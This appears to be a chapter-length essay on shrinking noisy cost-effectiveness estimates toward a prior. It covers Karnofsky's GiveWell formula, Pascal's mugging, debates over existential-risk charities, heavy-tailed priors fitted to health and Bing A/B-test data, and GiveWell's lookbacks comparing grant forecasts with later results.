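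Karnofsky thought that this way of choosing also defied common sense. It would require someone to let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, based on a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. It would also rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids the restaurant problem by giving every beer ten extra reviews of 3.66, the site's average. By the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or 3.97, and the one with 200 reviews scores 4.70. An estimate of a charity's value has no review count, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the adjustment for a normal prior and normal errors. The answer is the weighted average of prior and estimate described earlier.

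### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky then applied the formula to very large claims. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + X²), and therefore

adjusted value = X/(X² + 1).

The worth of a claim of X peaks at one half, when X is 1. For larger claims it is just under 1/X, so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01.

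Karnofsky offered this as an answer to a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had posed in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. However improbable the victim finds the threat, the stranger can name a number of deaths so large that paying has the higher expected value. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, but the mugger's numbers are finite. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that calculates every probability. A person would dismiss the threat, but such an AI might base its actions on tiny differences between tiny probabilities.

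A cautious victim might assume a 99.99% chance that a claim of value X is worthless. The expected value is then 0.0001X, which still grows without limit as X grows. For a claim of one million, it is 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth. A fixed allowance for error can therefore be far too small for large claims, even if it sounds very conservative.

### Which assumption makes larger claims count for less

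The result depends on a thin-tailed prior and on an error that grows with the claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, so larger claims would still count for more. A claim of 100 would be worth about 1, and a claim of 1,000 about 10.

When the error is as large as the claim, a claim of X is only √e, or about 1.65, times as likely if the action is worth X as if it is worth nothing. This ratio is the same for every X, so a larger claim provides no extra evidence to offset its lower prior probability. With a normal prior, that probability falls extremely fast as X grows.

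A heavier-tailed prior slows the decline. If true values follow a power law on both sides of zero, with a tail index α below 2, the adjusted value of a large claim X is proportional to X^(1−α). With an index of 1.5, a claim 100 times as large has a tenth of the adjusted value, instead of a hundredth as under a normal prior. With an index below 1, larger claims have higher adjusted values. Karnofsky's result therefore holds without a normal prior, but only if true values become rare faster than they grow.

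The decline disappears if the prior and the errors are both log-normal and the error is a fixed typical factor. To receive an estimate of 1,000, a speculative project truly worth 1 would need an error of four standard deviations. In Karnofsky's set-up, an error of one standard deviation is enough for a claim of any size. The planner's speculative projects therefore gain value as their estimates rise:

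| Claim | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Log-normal prior, typical error a factor of 5.6 | Log-normal prior, typical error factor equal to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 110 | 2.1 |

The first column of results is in standard deviations of the prior and the others are in multiples of the benchmark, so only the trends are comparable. GiveWell suggested that the analysis would also work for log-normal quantities after taking logarithms. Applying this literally gives the last column, where a claim of 1,000 is typically wrong by a factor of 1,000 and a claim of a million by a factor of a million. Larger claims count for less there, but their value falls toward the prior mean of 1.9, not toward zero.

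An error that grows with the size of the claim is plausible for a mugger, who can say "a million" as easily as "a thousand", but less so for an analyst who multiplies the same four uncertain inputs for every project. The analyst's inputs do not become less certain when their product is large.

### The reply on LessWrong

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Steven Kaas asked what Karnofsky's argument implied for charities that try to prevent human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, funded the reply.

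Kaas accepted the basic point and illustrated it with an imaginary invention that has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analysis gives the right value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If it gives 100, that value becomes about four times as likely as before, but the invention's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the best outcome were instead worth a million, with the same 0.01% chance, the expected value after an analysis that gave a million would be about 400. How much a high estimate should raise the expected value therefore depends on how quickly the prior probability falls as the possible value rises.

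Kaas also warned against counting the prior twice. Amodei's formula assumes that an estimate contains only evidence about the project, but a careful analyst may already have lowered it because such results are rare. If an analyst adjusts the speculative estimate of 100 to 6.5 and reports the 6.5, a planner who mistakes this for a raw estimate will adjust it again and get 2.8. If the analyst and the planner share the same prior, the planner should use the reported figure unchanged. The problem is harder when the analyst has made some of the adjustment informally, for instance by dropping arguments that seemed too good to be true.

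Kaas mainly objected that Karnofsky's priors almost rule out large values. Under a normal prior, the density at ten standard deviations from the mean is e^−50 of its value at the mean, or about 1 in 5 × 10^21. One of Karnofsky's charts combined an estimate of 10, with an error of 1, with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. Such an estimate would occur about once in a trillion tries, so anyone who saw it should doubt the prior or the stated error before averaging the estimate with the prior. Kaas also quoted Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is at least seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions.

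A thought experiment adapted from Kaas illustrates how small a prior of e^−50 is. In it, a magic coin always lands heads if a vast benefit is real and is otherwise fair. Each head therefore doubles the odds that the benefit is real. Someone starting from odds of e^−50 would need 72 heads in a row to think the benefit as likely to be real as not, but most people would be convinced much sooner.

Kaas proposed replacing the normal model with one in which the true value is either the estimate E or zero. If the estimate has a probability p of being right, the expected value is pE. One talk estimated that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar, while Kaas put the cost of saving a life through international aid at about $1,000. By these estimates, the research saves about 10,000 times as many lives per dollar, so if only present lives count, aid is better only when p is below roughly 1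 in 10,000. Karnofsky's formula is equivalent to setting p at 1/(X² + 1) for a claim of X, which is about one in 100 million when X is 10,000.

This model clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it, because p should itself depend on E. Anyone who picks a modest p and then multiplies it by an enormous E repeats the argument that works for the mugger. Kaas gave one example of a prior that avoids this, a power law with a tail index of 1.5 for the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars. Under this prior, a charity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of saving at least 100,000.

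We can combine this prior with the zero-or-E model to find how much evidence the larger claim needs. Suppose each estimate is L times as likely if the claim is true as if the charity achieves nothing.

| Strength of evidence (L) | Expected lives saved, claim of 1,000 | Expected lives saved, claim of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 275 | 220 | 27 |
| 9,000 | 900 | 890 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

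The larger claim is worth more only if L exceeds about 9,000. Kaas thought such strong evidence was possible because ordinary local charities do not produce plausible calculations showing enormous benefits. But gross errors limit how strong that evidence can be. If one worthless project in 275 received such an estimate by mistake, L could not exceed 275, and the smaller claim would be worth about eight times as much as the larger one.

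### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had never disagreed with the post's title. He was arguing against the claim that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction makes a charity the best one to support. He had not advocated adjusting twice for the same reason. If only 10% of studies of some kind can be replicated, an analyst can build that into the estimate, then adjust separately because a claim to have found the best action is unlikely to be true. He had also repeated his analysis with log-normal distributions, using the correct formula for the mean, and reported that the results changed little. This can happen when errors are large or grow with the size of the claim, but the table above shows that it is not true of log-normal distributions in general.

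Karnofsky replied to the objection about thin priors that his prior was about how much better one action is than another, and that he had not assigned a tiny probability to any particular event. He thought people who favored long shots neglected the indirect effects of ordinary good deeds. If saving a child slightly improves humanity's long-run prospects, then aid also has a small chance of enormous benefits, and the gap in value between aid and preventing extinction narrows. Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect, faster economic growth, and found it far too small to close the gap. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who also commented, thought the indirect effects could be large.

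Beckstead added that the prior should describe the value people could have *expected* at the time, so a few spectacular successes do not refute a narrow prior. Similarly, a hundredfold rise in a share's price does not prove that investors could have known the share was cheap. This weakens the argument from vaccination, but only for programs whose success was hard to foresee.

Karnofsky also denied that assigning a tiny probability is unreasonable in itself. If someone announces a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, a listener who gave that number a probability of 10^−100 will believe the announcement at once. Kaas had made a similar point about meeting a friend in a foreign country. In both cases the evidence is strong because it would be very unlikely if the claim were false. A mugger's threat is weaker evidence because a liar can name a huge number as easily as an honest person can.

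By the end, the two sides agreed that the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one, and that a charity working to prevent extinction needs a strong case that it can make a difference. Yudkowsky also rejected arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, and said he would not start a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The two sides still disagreed about how strong the case has to be and, Karnofsky thought, about whether MIRI had made one.

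### Priors that nobody has

Chris Smith, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, later doubted that anyone could choose these priors sensibly. Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) accepts that Bayesian adjustment works for an organization with plenty of data on past estimates and results, but argues that philanthropists rarely have such data. It therefore describes telling them to use a prior as a *wrong-way reduction*, the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a tidy method that needs something nobody has.

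Chris Smith thinks that making up a prior only relabels ignorance. If atheists were asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, one might answer 10%, another 1% and another 0.001%, and none could explain why the figure was not twice as high. Calculations that treat these numbers like the odds of a coin toss can give wildly different results. Different priors about charities can too. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry assumed that a charity saving a life for $100 was at the threshold of the best 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities spanned four powers of ten in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they spanned only one.

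Karnofsky had said that formal adjustments are usually impractical and that intuition often draws on more information than a formula does. Chris Smith replied that someone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. He concluded that Karnofsky's method is ordinary critical thinking and should not be called Bayesian. Amodei had come close to conceding this in 2011, when he wrote that the calculation was meant to show that taking estimates literally is misleading, and that it would be much harder to use for computing exact values.

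Defenders of Bayesian methods answered that the problem remains even without explicit probabilities. A funder that favors projects that look good under several models, as Chris Smith recommends, is still selecting on noisy judgments, so the projects it picks will tend to disappoint. Taking an estimate literally also assumes a prior, one in which enormous values are no rarer than ordinary ones.

A planner can also try several reasonable priors and see which conclusions hold under all of them. Earlier, varying the planner's assumptions changed the ranking of its two leading projects but left the large discount on the speculative one in place. Chris Smith accepted this looser use of a skeptical prior. His objection applies more strongly to close rankings based on invented figures than to the general advice to discount rough and extreme estimates.

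### What adjustment leaves open

Even a planner with the right prior may find that a small chance of a vast benefit outweighs everything else. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) explores this through a dialogue. Pascal has given up his wallet, which he values at one happy day, for a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 happy days, an expected gain of 100 days. His friend Arnauld suggests that he plan for mistakes in his probabilities.

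In Russell's first model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his guess is uninformative, and the chance averages about 5 × 10^−17 whatever he guesses. Each mugger hears Pascal's guess and offers a reward that makes the deal look worth 1.5 days. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the deal is really worth 0.75 days and he should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as much, so the deal is really worth about 7,500 days and he should accept. Pascal therefore pays the muggers he considers less likely to be honest, because a surprisingly low guess is probably an underestimate.

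Russell's second model is closer to the planner's. The true probabilities are log-normal with a median of 10^−16 and a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten. The shrinkage factor is 4/13, or 0.31, the same as for the planner's speculative projects. If Pascal's estimate is 10^−12, the adjusted median is about 590 times lower. But the remaining uncertainty is typically a factor of 46 either way, which makes the mean about 1,500 times the median, so Pascal should raise his estimate to 2.6 × 10^−12. Russell reports that Pascal should divide the estimate by 225, but this figure seems to come from using the reciprocal of the remaining variance where the formula needs the variance itself.

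| Estimated probability | Change in the median | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | divided by 14,000 | divided by 9 |
| 10^−12 | divided by 590 | multiplied by 2.6 |
| 10^−20 | multiplied by 590 | multiplied by 900,000 |

The correction strengthens Russell's conclusion that allowing for error does not protect Pascal from the mugger. The adjusted probability is still above zero, so the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal attractive. Karnofsky's formula prevents this because its discount, X² + 1, grows faster than the reward. Russell's Pascal corrects only the probability and takes the promised reward as given. To justify refusing the deal, he would have to believe that a larger promised reward makes the promise proportionally less likely to be true.

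Kaas notes that priors favoring simple hypotheses do not fall fast enough to offset the growing stakes, because an immense number can have a very short description. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for a faster decline. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the chance of being that person falls as 1/N and cancels the larger stakes. Kaas objects that this kind of reasoning is itself uncertain, and that any fair chance that it is wrong brings the problem back.

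Hiller and Hasan (2025), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue instead that keeping the wallet might also lead to some vast reward nobody has mentioned, and that if there are many such possibilities on each side, Pascal can discount the one the mugger named. This argument requires the possibilities to be symmetric. But the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* appeals to research on extinction risks and humanity's long-term potential, which gives the victim at least some reason to think one choice is more likely to pay off than the other.

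In some cases the small probability is well founded. Kaas estimates that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. Searches costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size. With a world population of about 10 billion, removing a one in a million risk saves 10,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. That is ten times Kaas's figure for aid. But if humanity's whole future matters more than about ten times as much as everyone now alive, the searches were the better use of money. The probability comes from a measured rate, so adjusting for estimation error would barely change it, and the remaining question is the moral one of how much future people matter.

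A planner could limit the influence of such cases by putting an upper bound on how much any outcome counts. Suppose the value of n good lives is 1 − 1/n², which never reaches 1. No mugger could then offer enough to make up for a tiny probability. But the planner would also choose ten good lives for certain, worth 0.99, over a 90% chance of any larger number, worth less than 0.9. Karnofsky rejected such bounds. He thought a donor should be willing to pay $100 for a 1 in N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, if the calculation is well supported.

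## Measuring how widely true values are spread

Karnofsky and his critics disagreed largely about how common extremely good projects are. Published collections of cost-effectiveness estimates show how much the estimates vary, but that variation combines real differences between projects with errors in measuring them. A heavy tail in the estimates could come from a few excellent projects, a few bad calculations, or both.

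### Separating real differences from errors

If errors multiply the true value and are independent of it, the variances of the logarithms add:

s² = τ² + σ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the log estimates, τ that of the log true values and σ that of the errors. The list gives s, but many combinations of τ and σ fit it equally well. The shrinkage factor is τ²/s², or 1 − σ²/s², so a planner who knows s still needs to know the size of the errors.

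In 2023 Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours compiled the available collections in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* The largest cover global health (DCP2 and its third edition, DCP3), public health programs assessed by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and US social policies assessed by a Washington State institute. The last two columns of the table give the shrinkage factor if estimates are typically off by a factor of 3.2 or 6.3.

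| Collection | Log10 SD of estimates | Shrinkage factor, error SD 0.5 | Shrinkage factor, error SD 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| DCP3 | 0.73 | 0.53 | impossible |
| NICE public health | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Washington State, positive results only | 0.70 | 0.49 | impossible |

A DCP2 intervention estimated at 50 times the median would have an adjusted value of 28 times the median with the smaller errors, but only 5.5 times with the larger ones. We can't tell from the estimates alone which error size is right. We can set an upper limit, since independent errors of 0.8 alone would spread DCP3's estimates more widely than they are. The planner's prior, with a τ of 0.5, would fit DCP3 if the errors in DCP3's estimates were typically a factor of 3.4, and DCP2 if the errors in DCP2's were typically a factor of 6.6.

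If two teams independently estimate the same projects, the covariance between their log estimates equals τ², because unrelated errors cancel out on average. Errors from a source that both teams use will look like real differences between projects, so this method tends to overstate τ.

### Claims that interventions differ by orders of magnitude

Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) reports that the best interventions in DCP2 were about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. It also reports that if two interventions were picked at random, the better one would be 100 times as good as the other on average. A few extreme pairs account for most of that average. In a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.96 in log10 units, half of all pairs differ by less than a factor of about 8.

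80,000 Hours found similar patterns in other fields. In most of the larger collections, the top 2.5% of interventions averaged 20 to 200 times the median and 8 to 20 times the mean. The mean is the better comparison for a donor who would otherwise choose at random, because they would sometimes pick one of the best interventions by chance.

Todd guessed that the top 2.5% are truly 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. For a log-normal, this corresponds to a τ between about 0.23 and 0.56, so the planner's 0.5 is toward the top of the range. Todd's guess is lower than the measured spread mainly because of estimation error. Todd also noted that the best opportunities may already have funding, as most childhood vaccination does. On the other hand, the collections leave out hard-to-measure work, such as research and lobbying, and differences between places. Malaria death rates are about 50 times as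 high in Burkina Faso as in India, which matters a great deal for bed nets.

To quantify estimation error, Todd used a method from the researcher Greg Lewis that starts from the correlation between estimates and true values. If that correlation is 0.9, the top interventions are worth about half their estimates, and if it is 0.5, they are worth a fiftieth. In the log-normal model, the shrinkage factor is the square of the correlation between the logarithms, so these correlations give factors of 0.81 and 0.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for DCP2, so choosing between 0.9 and 0.5 again means guessing about the errors.

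The compilation has some mistakes of its own. It puts the average of DCP2's top 25% at 794 DALYs per $1,000 and the average of its top 2.5% at 250, but the top 2.5% can't have the lower average. Someone probably misplaced the decimal point in 79.4, which would fit the rest of the table. The appendix gives education programs in poor countries a log10 standard deviation of 0.5, but their mean is 11 times their median. A log-normal with that standard deviation would have a mean only 1.9 times its median, so the correct value is probably closer to 0.95.

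The data also still include DCP2's mistaken deworming figure. Dividing it by 100 would lower the standard deviation of the logarithms only from 0.96 to about 0.95. But deworming accounts for more than 40% of the combined value of the three or so interventions in the top 2.5%, so comparisons between the best interventions and the average are much less reliable than the standard deviation.

Even an accurate standard deviation can mislead a planner who cares about the best options. A log-normal with DCP2's spread would have a mean 11.5 times its median, but DCP2's mean is less than 5 times its median. Chance explains some of this gap, since a sample of 107 often misses the rare high values that raise the mean. The rest of the gap suggests that much of the spread comes from very poor interventions. The Washington State figure, by contrast, leaves out the 19% of policies that did more harm than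 good, because negative values have no logarithm.

### Log-normal or power law

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Dickens (2025) fitted a power law with a tail index of 1.11 to the same 93 DCP3 estimates. The fit was good, but a log-normal fitted just as well. Joshua Blake objected in the comments that the title was therefore unjustified, since the two shapes can lead to different decisions about extreme projects.

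Dickens also simulated how estimation error affects the index. If errors were typically a factor of 1.6, a true index of 1.15 would produce the measured 1.11. If errors were typically a factor of 2.7, the true index would need to be about 1.8. For the planner's speculative projects, the constant power-law discount is about 7 with an index of 1.15 and 48 with an index of 1.8.

This bias arises because the fit uses all the estimates, most of which are not in the tail. Log-normal errors leave the index of the far tail unchanged, so a planner with enough extreme estimates could avoid the bias by fitting only those. This fails if the errors also have a power-law tail. The tail of the estimates then has the lower of the true values' index and the errors' index, so the true values may have a much lighter tail than the estimates.

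A few dozen points are too few in any case. The usual formula takes the k estimates above some cutoff c and sets

1/α = the average of ln(estimate/c).

The measured index has a standard error of about α/√k, where α is the true index and k is the number of estimates. With 30 estimates and a true index of 1.5, the standard error is 0.27 and the 95% range is roughly 1 to 2. The speculative discount varies about twentyfold over that range. A gross error in one of the 30 estimates, making it 100 times too high, would also raise the average logarithm from 0.67 to 0.82 and lower the measured index from 1.5 to 1.2.

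### Bing experiments with known errors

Online companies have much better data. In an A/B test, a website shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Sampling theory gives the size of each test's error, which removes the main obstacle to measuring the spread of true effects. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) measures this spread for changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine.

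*A/B Testing*, an early draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), covers 1,466 tests with an average of 19 million users each. The main outcome was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The researchers dropped tests with signs of technical faults because a few faulty results could look like a heavy tail.

The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, and the standard errors averaged 0.029%. Subtracting the error variance gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.75. But one test, with a measured gain of 1.5%, accounts for 40% of the variance, and without it the factor would be 0.58. The middle half of the results spanned only 0.036 percentage points, about as much as errors alone would produce. No single shrinkage factor therefore suits all the results, because most were nearly all noise and a handful were nearly all real.

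If errors are normal with a known standard deviation σ, only one distribution of true effects can produce a given distribution of results. The proof uses characteristic functions, a transform that turns sums of independent quantities into products. Each result is the sum of a true effect and an error, so dividing the characteristic function of the results by that of the errors, e^(−σ²t²/2), gives the characteristic function of the true effects. In practice, Azevedo and colleagues assumed that true effects follow a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and found the center, width and tail index that made the results most likely.

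The tail index was 1.15 for the main outcome, between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-run measures, and about 4 for two measures of long-run use, so the heaviness of the tail depends on the measure. The draft also shows that simpler methods are fragile. For one long-run measure, a line through the 30 largest results gave an index of 2.36, compared with 4 from the full fit.

The marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the later paper's finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. This concentration of gains is why Azevedo and colleagues recommend many small tests over a few large ones when tails are very heavy.

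The recommendation depends on whether the tail index is below 3. A test with n users has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that beat zero by several standard errors, so it reliably catches ideas better than some value c, which is also proportional to 1/√n. With a tail index of α, the total value of those ideas is proportional to

∫ x · x^−(α+1) dx from c upward, which is proportional to c^−(α−1), or n^((α−1)/2).

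With an index of 1.3, the exponent is 0.15, so a test with a quarter of the users keeps 81% of its value, and the company can run four of them. With an index above 3, the exponent is more than 1, and splitting the users would lose more value than it gained. This is an approximation for small tests, but the fitted model gave a similar answer for Bing, where a test with 1 million users would have had 75% of the value of one with 20 million. The newsletter quotes an estimate that testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise productivity by 17%, if the extra ideas were as good as the rest.

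A planner whose projects have heavy-tailed values might likewise do better to study many of them briefly than a few in depth. But the errors in a small A/B test are close to normal, while a quick cost-effectiveness estimate may contain a gross error. If the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, the projects that look best in a broad search will mostly be overestimates. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying Bing's results to anti-poverty programs.

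### Estimating the prior from past estimates

*Empirical Bayes* methods use past estimates to estimate the prior. For a log-normal prior, the planner takes the logarithms of its past estimates for similar projects and uses their average as the center of the prior. It then subtracts the average error variance from the variance of these logarithms to get τ². If the result is negative, the data show no real differences between the projects, and every estimate should shrink all the way to the center.

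The accuracy of the result depends on the error figures and the number of past projects. With 40 estimates, the measured standard deviation, s, is uncertain by about 11%. If all 40 projects were speculative, s would be 0.90 give or take 0.10, and the estimate of τ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.66. If all 40 were well-studied, the estimate would be between about 0.43 and 0.57. A planner should therefore estimate the prior mainly from well-studied projects, provided the speculative ones are similar enough to share it.

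A heavy-tailed prior needs a different calculation. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) used a Student's t prior with an index of 1.31 for a typical Bing test. The next table compares their adjusted values with those from a normal prior that they matched to the mean and variance of the data.

| Measured gain | In standard errors | Adjusted, Student's t prior | Adjusted, normal prior |
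|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, when a measured gain is 1.5 times as large, the estimated true gain is five times as large. The normal prior overestimates the true gain for the smaller result and underestimates it for the larger one.

The Student's t prior has no simple formula for the adjusted value. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) gets similar behavior by mixing several normal distributions. The analyst divides each past result by its standard error to get a z-score, then fits a mixture of normals centered on zero to these scores. Each component's variance v includes an error variance of 1, so its shrinkage factor is (v − 1)/v. To adjust a new result, the analyst multiplies it by a weighted average of these factors, where each weight is the chance that the result came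 from that component.

For example, suppose 80% of z-scores come from a component with variance 1.25 and 20% from one with variance 10. Their shrinkage factors are 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. A z-score of 2 has a 26% chance of coming from the wide component, so its average shrinkage factor is 0.385 and its adjusted value is 0.77. A z-score of 5 almost certainly came from the wide component, so its adjusted value is 4.5.

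### Correcting the winner without a prior

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a correction that needs no prior in *Inference on Winners* (2019). It needs only the estimates and the size of their errors. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, the winning estimate is V with an error standard deviation of σ, and the runner-up's estimate is R. The winner could not have won with an estimate below R, so its estimate comes from a normal distribution with everything below R cut off. The corrected value is the true value μ for which V would be the median of that distribution:

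[1 − Φ((V − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)] = ½,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal quantity is below z. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and then 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

The correction is larger when the winner's lead is smaller. It lowers V by 0.03σ if the lead is 2σ, by 0.3σ if the lead is σ, by 1.1σ if the lead is half of σ, and by almost 7σ if the lead is a tenth of σ. Because the correction is so extreme in near ties, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid version, which keeps the corrected value within a range wide enough to cover all the options' true values at once.

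If the planner applies the basic method to the logarithms of its two leading estimates, the speculative project is ahead by 1.33 error standard deviations and its estimate falls only from 100 to 77, whereas the planner's prior reduces it to 6.5. The basic method, like Ben-Haim's, ignores how rare such good projects are. It is more useful when the options have no comparable past projects and the planner therefore has no data to estimate a prior from.

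## What happened when cost-effectiveness estimates were checked

To learn how large the errors in a set of estimates are, someone has to check the estimates after the projects have run. Few funders do this, but GiveWell has published a series of such reviews since 2025. According to *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, GiveWell typically waits two to three years after making a grant, gathers data from the charity and other sources, builds a new cost-effectiveness model and compares the result with its original estimate.

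### Six grants

The table covers six of these grants. The estimates are multiples of GiveWell's benchmark, except for the malaria nets, where they are the expected and measured falls in child deaths. The ratio is the later figure divided by the earlier one.

| Grant | First estimate | Later estimate | Ratio | Main cause of the change | Why GiveWell checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria | 11 | 25 | 2.3 | Half the cost per child | Planned review |
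| Fortify Health, iron in Indian flour | 5 | about 10 | 2 | Half the cost per person | Planned review |
| Results for Development, pneumonia drugs in Tanzania | 5 | 9 | 1.8 | New figures for drug supply and costs | Review of five similar programs |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the DRC | 25% fewer deaths | about 25% fewer | 1 | None | Planned review |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in East Africa | 7 | 5, then lower | 0.33 | A third as many users | Another study contradicted the charity's data |
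| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 24 | 2 to 11, by state | 0.2 | Less deficiency, and more children covered anyway | Planned review |

The ratio for the dispensers compares numbers of users, because GiveWell published the figure of 5 before surveys showed the full shortfall. The ratio for Helen Keller compares deaths averted.

New Incentives gives parents in northern Nigeria small cash payments for getting their children vaccinated. GiveWell expected a $17 million grant to avert 4,300 deaths and now thinks it averted about 7,900. The program cost about $20 per child instead of $40. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and the falling value of Nigeria's currency. The currency's fall was arguably good luck rather than an error in the estimate, but GiveWell has not worked out how much each cause contributed.

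Fortify Health pays for flour mills to add iron to their flour. GiveWell's *Fortify Health* estimated that the program would be 5 times as cost-effective as the benchmark during the grant, after allowing for a 40% chance that growth would take twice as long as planned. The charity aimed to work with 83 commercial mills within three years. It reached 125, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, and GiveWell now thinks the grant was about twice as cost-effective as it first projected.

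Both programs became much cheaper per person as they grew. If this is common, GiveWell may be underestimating other young programs in the same way. It planned to investigate this possibility after its *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives.

### Programs that helped fewer people than expected

Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give young children vitamin A capsules. In its first two years in five new Nigerian states, it delivered about 11 million capsules, as planned, and spent slightly more than expected. GiveWell still cut its estimate of the deaths averted from 2,200 to 450, because the children needed the program less than GiveWell had assumed.

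GiveWell had assumed that 5% of children would get vitamin A without Helen Keller's help, a rough guess it used for every country. It now puts the figure at about 45% for these states, so the share of children who gain from the program falls from 95% to 55%, which lowers the benefit by 42%. A new national survey also led GiveWell to lower its estimate of vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria from 25% to 14%, which cuts the remaining benefit by roughly 45%. Together these changes leave about a third of the original figure. In three of the five states, the program also turned out to be only 2 or 3 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, compared with a national average of about 9 times.

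Evidence Action installs chlorine dispensers beside shared water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell granted about $65 million for this in 2022. Installation went to plan, and the charity's monitoring in 2023 found that 56% of people were chlorinating their water, compared with GiveWell's forecast of 55%. But GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant describes how, in March 2024, researchers studying some of the same Kenyan villages reported much lower use. Evidence Action then surveyed 69 villages and concluded that about 40% fewer people in Kenya used the dispensers than it had thought.

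GiveWell had no such data for Uganda or Malawi, so it assumed a 25% shortfall there and lowered its overall estimate from 7 to 5 times the benchmark. According to Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, independent surveys then found that about 70% fewer people in those two countries had detectable chlorine in their water than the organization's own monitoring had indicated. GiveWell had already taken 10% off the monitoring figures, so the true number of users was about a third of its original estimate. If benefits fell in proportion, the grant was worth a little over 2 times the benchmark, and the first review had found less than half of the eventual fall.

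GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* counts five or six problems that contributed to the gap. Evidence Action's field staff chose households from lists that favored known users, measured chlorine by matching colors by eye, and worked alongside the people running the program, who wanted it to succeed. Biases in the same direction multiply, so five that each overstated use by 27% would together overstate it by a factor of 3.3. Supervisors had phoned 5% to 10% of the surveyed households, but the calls tested whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the procedure was accurate.

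### Measuring deaths directly

The review of malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is the only one of the six that included an attempt to measure deaths. Net campaigns reached the country's provinces at different times. GiveWell compared deaths among children born just before a campaign with deaths among those born after it, adjusting for each province's existing trend. Children born after a campaign were about a quarter less likely to die, close to what GiveWell had predicted.

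The match is less exact than it looks. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* explains that the analysis covers only rural areas where conditions are more suitable for malaria than in the median area. Nets probably save fewer lives elsewhere, so the average effect across the grant could be smaller.

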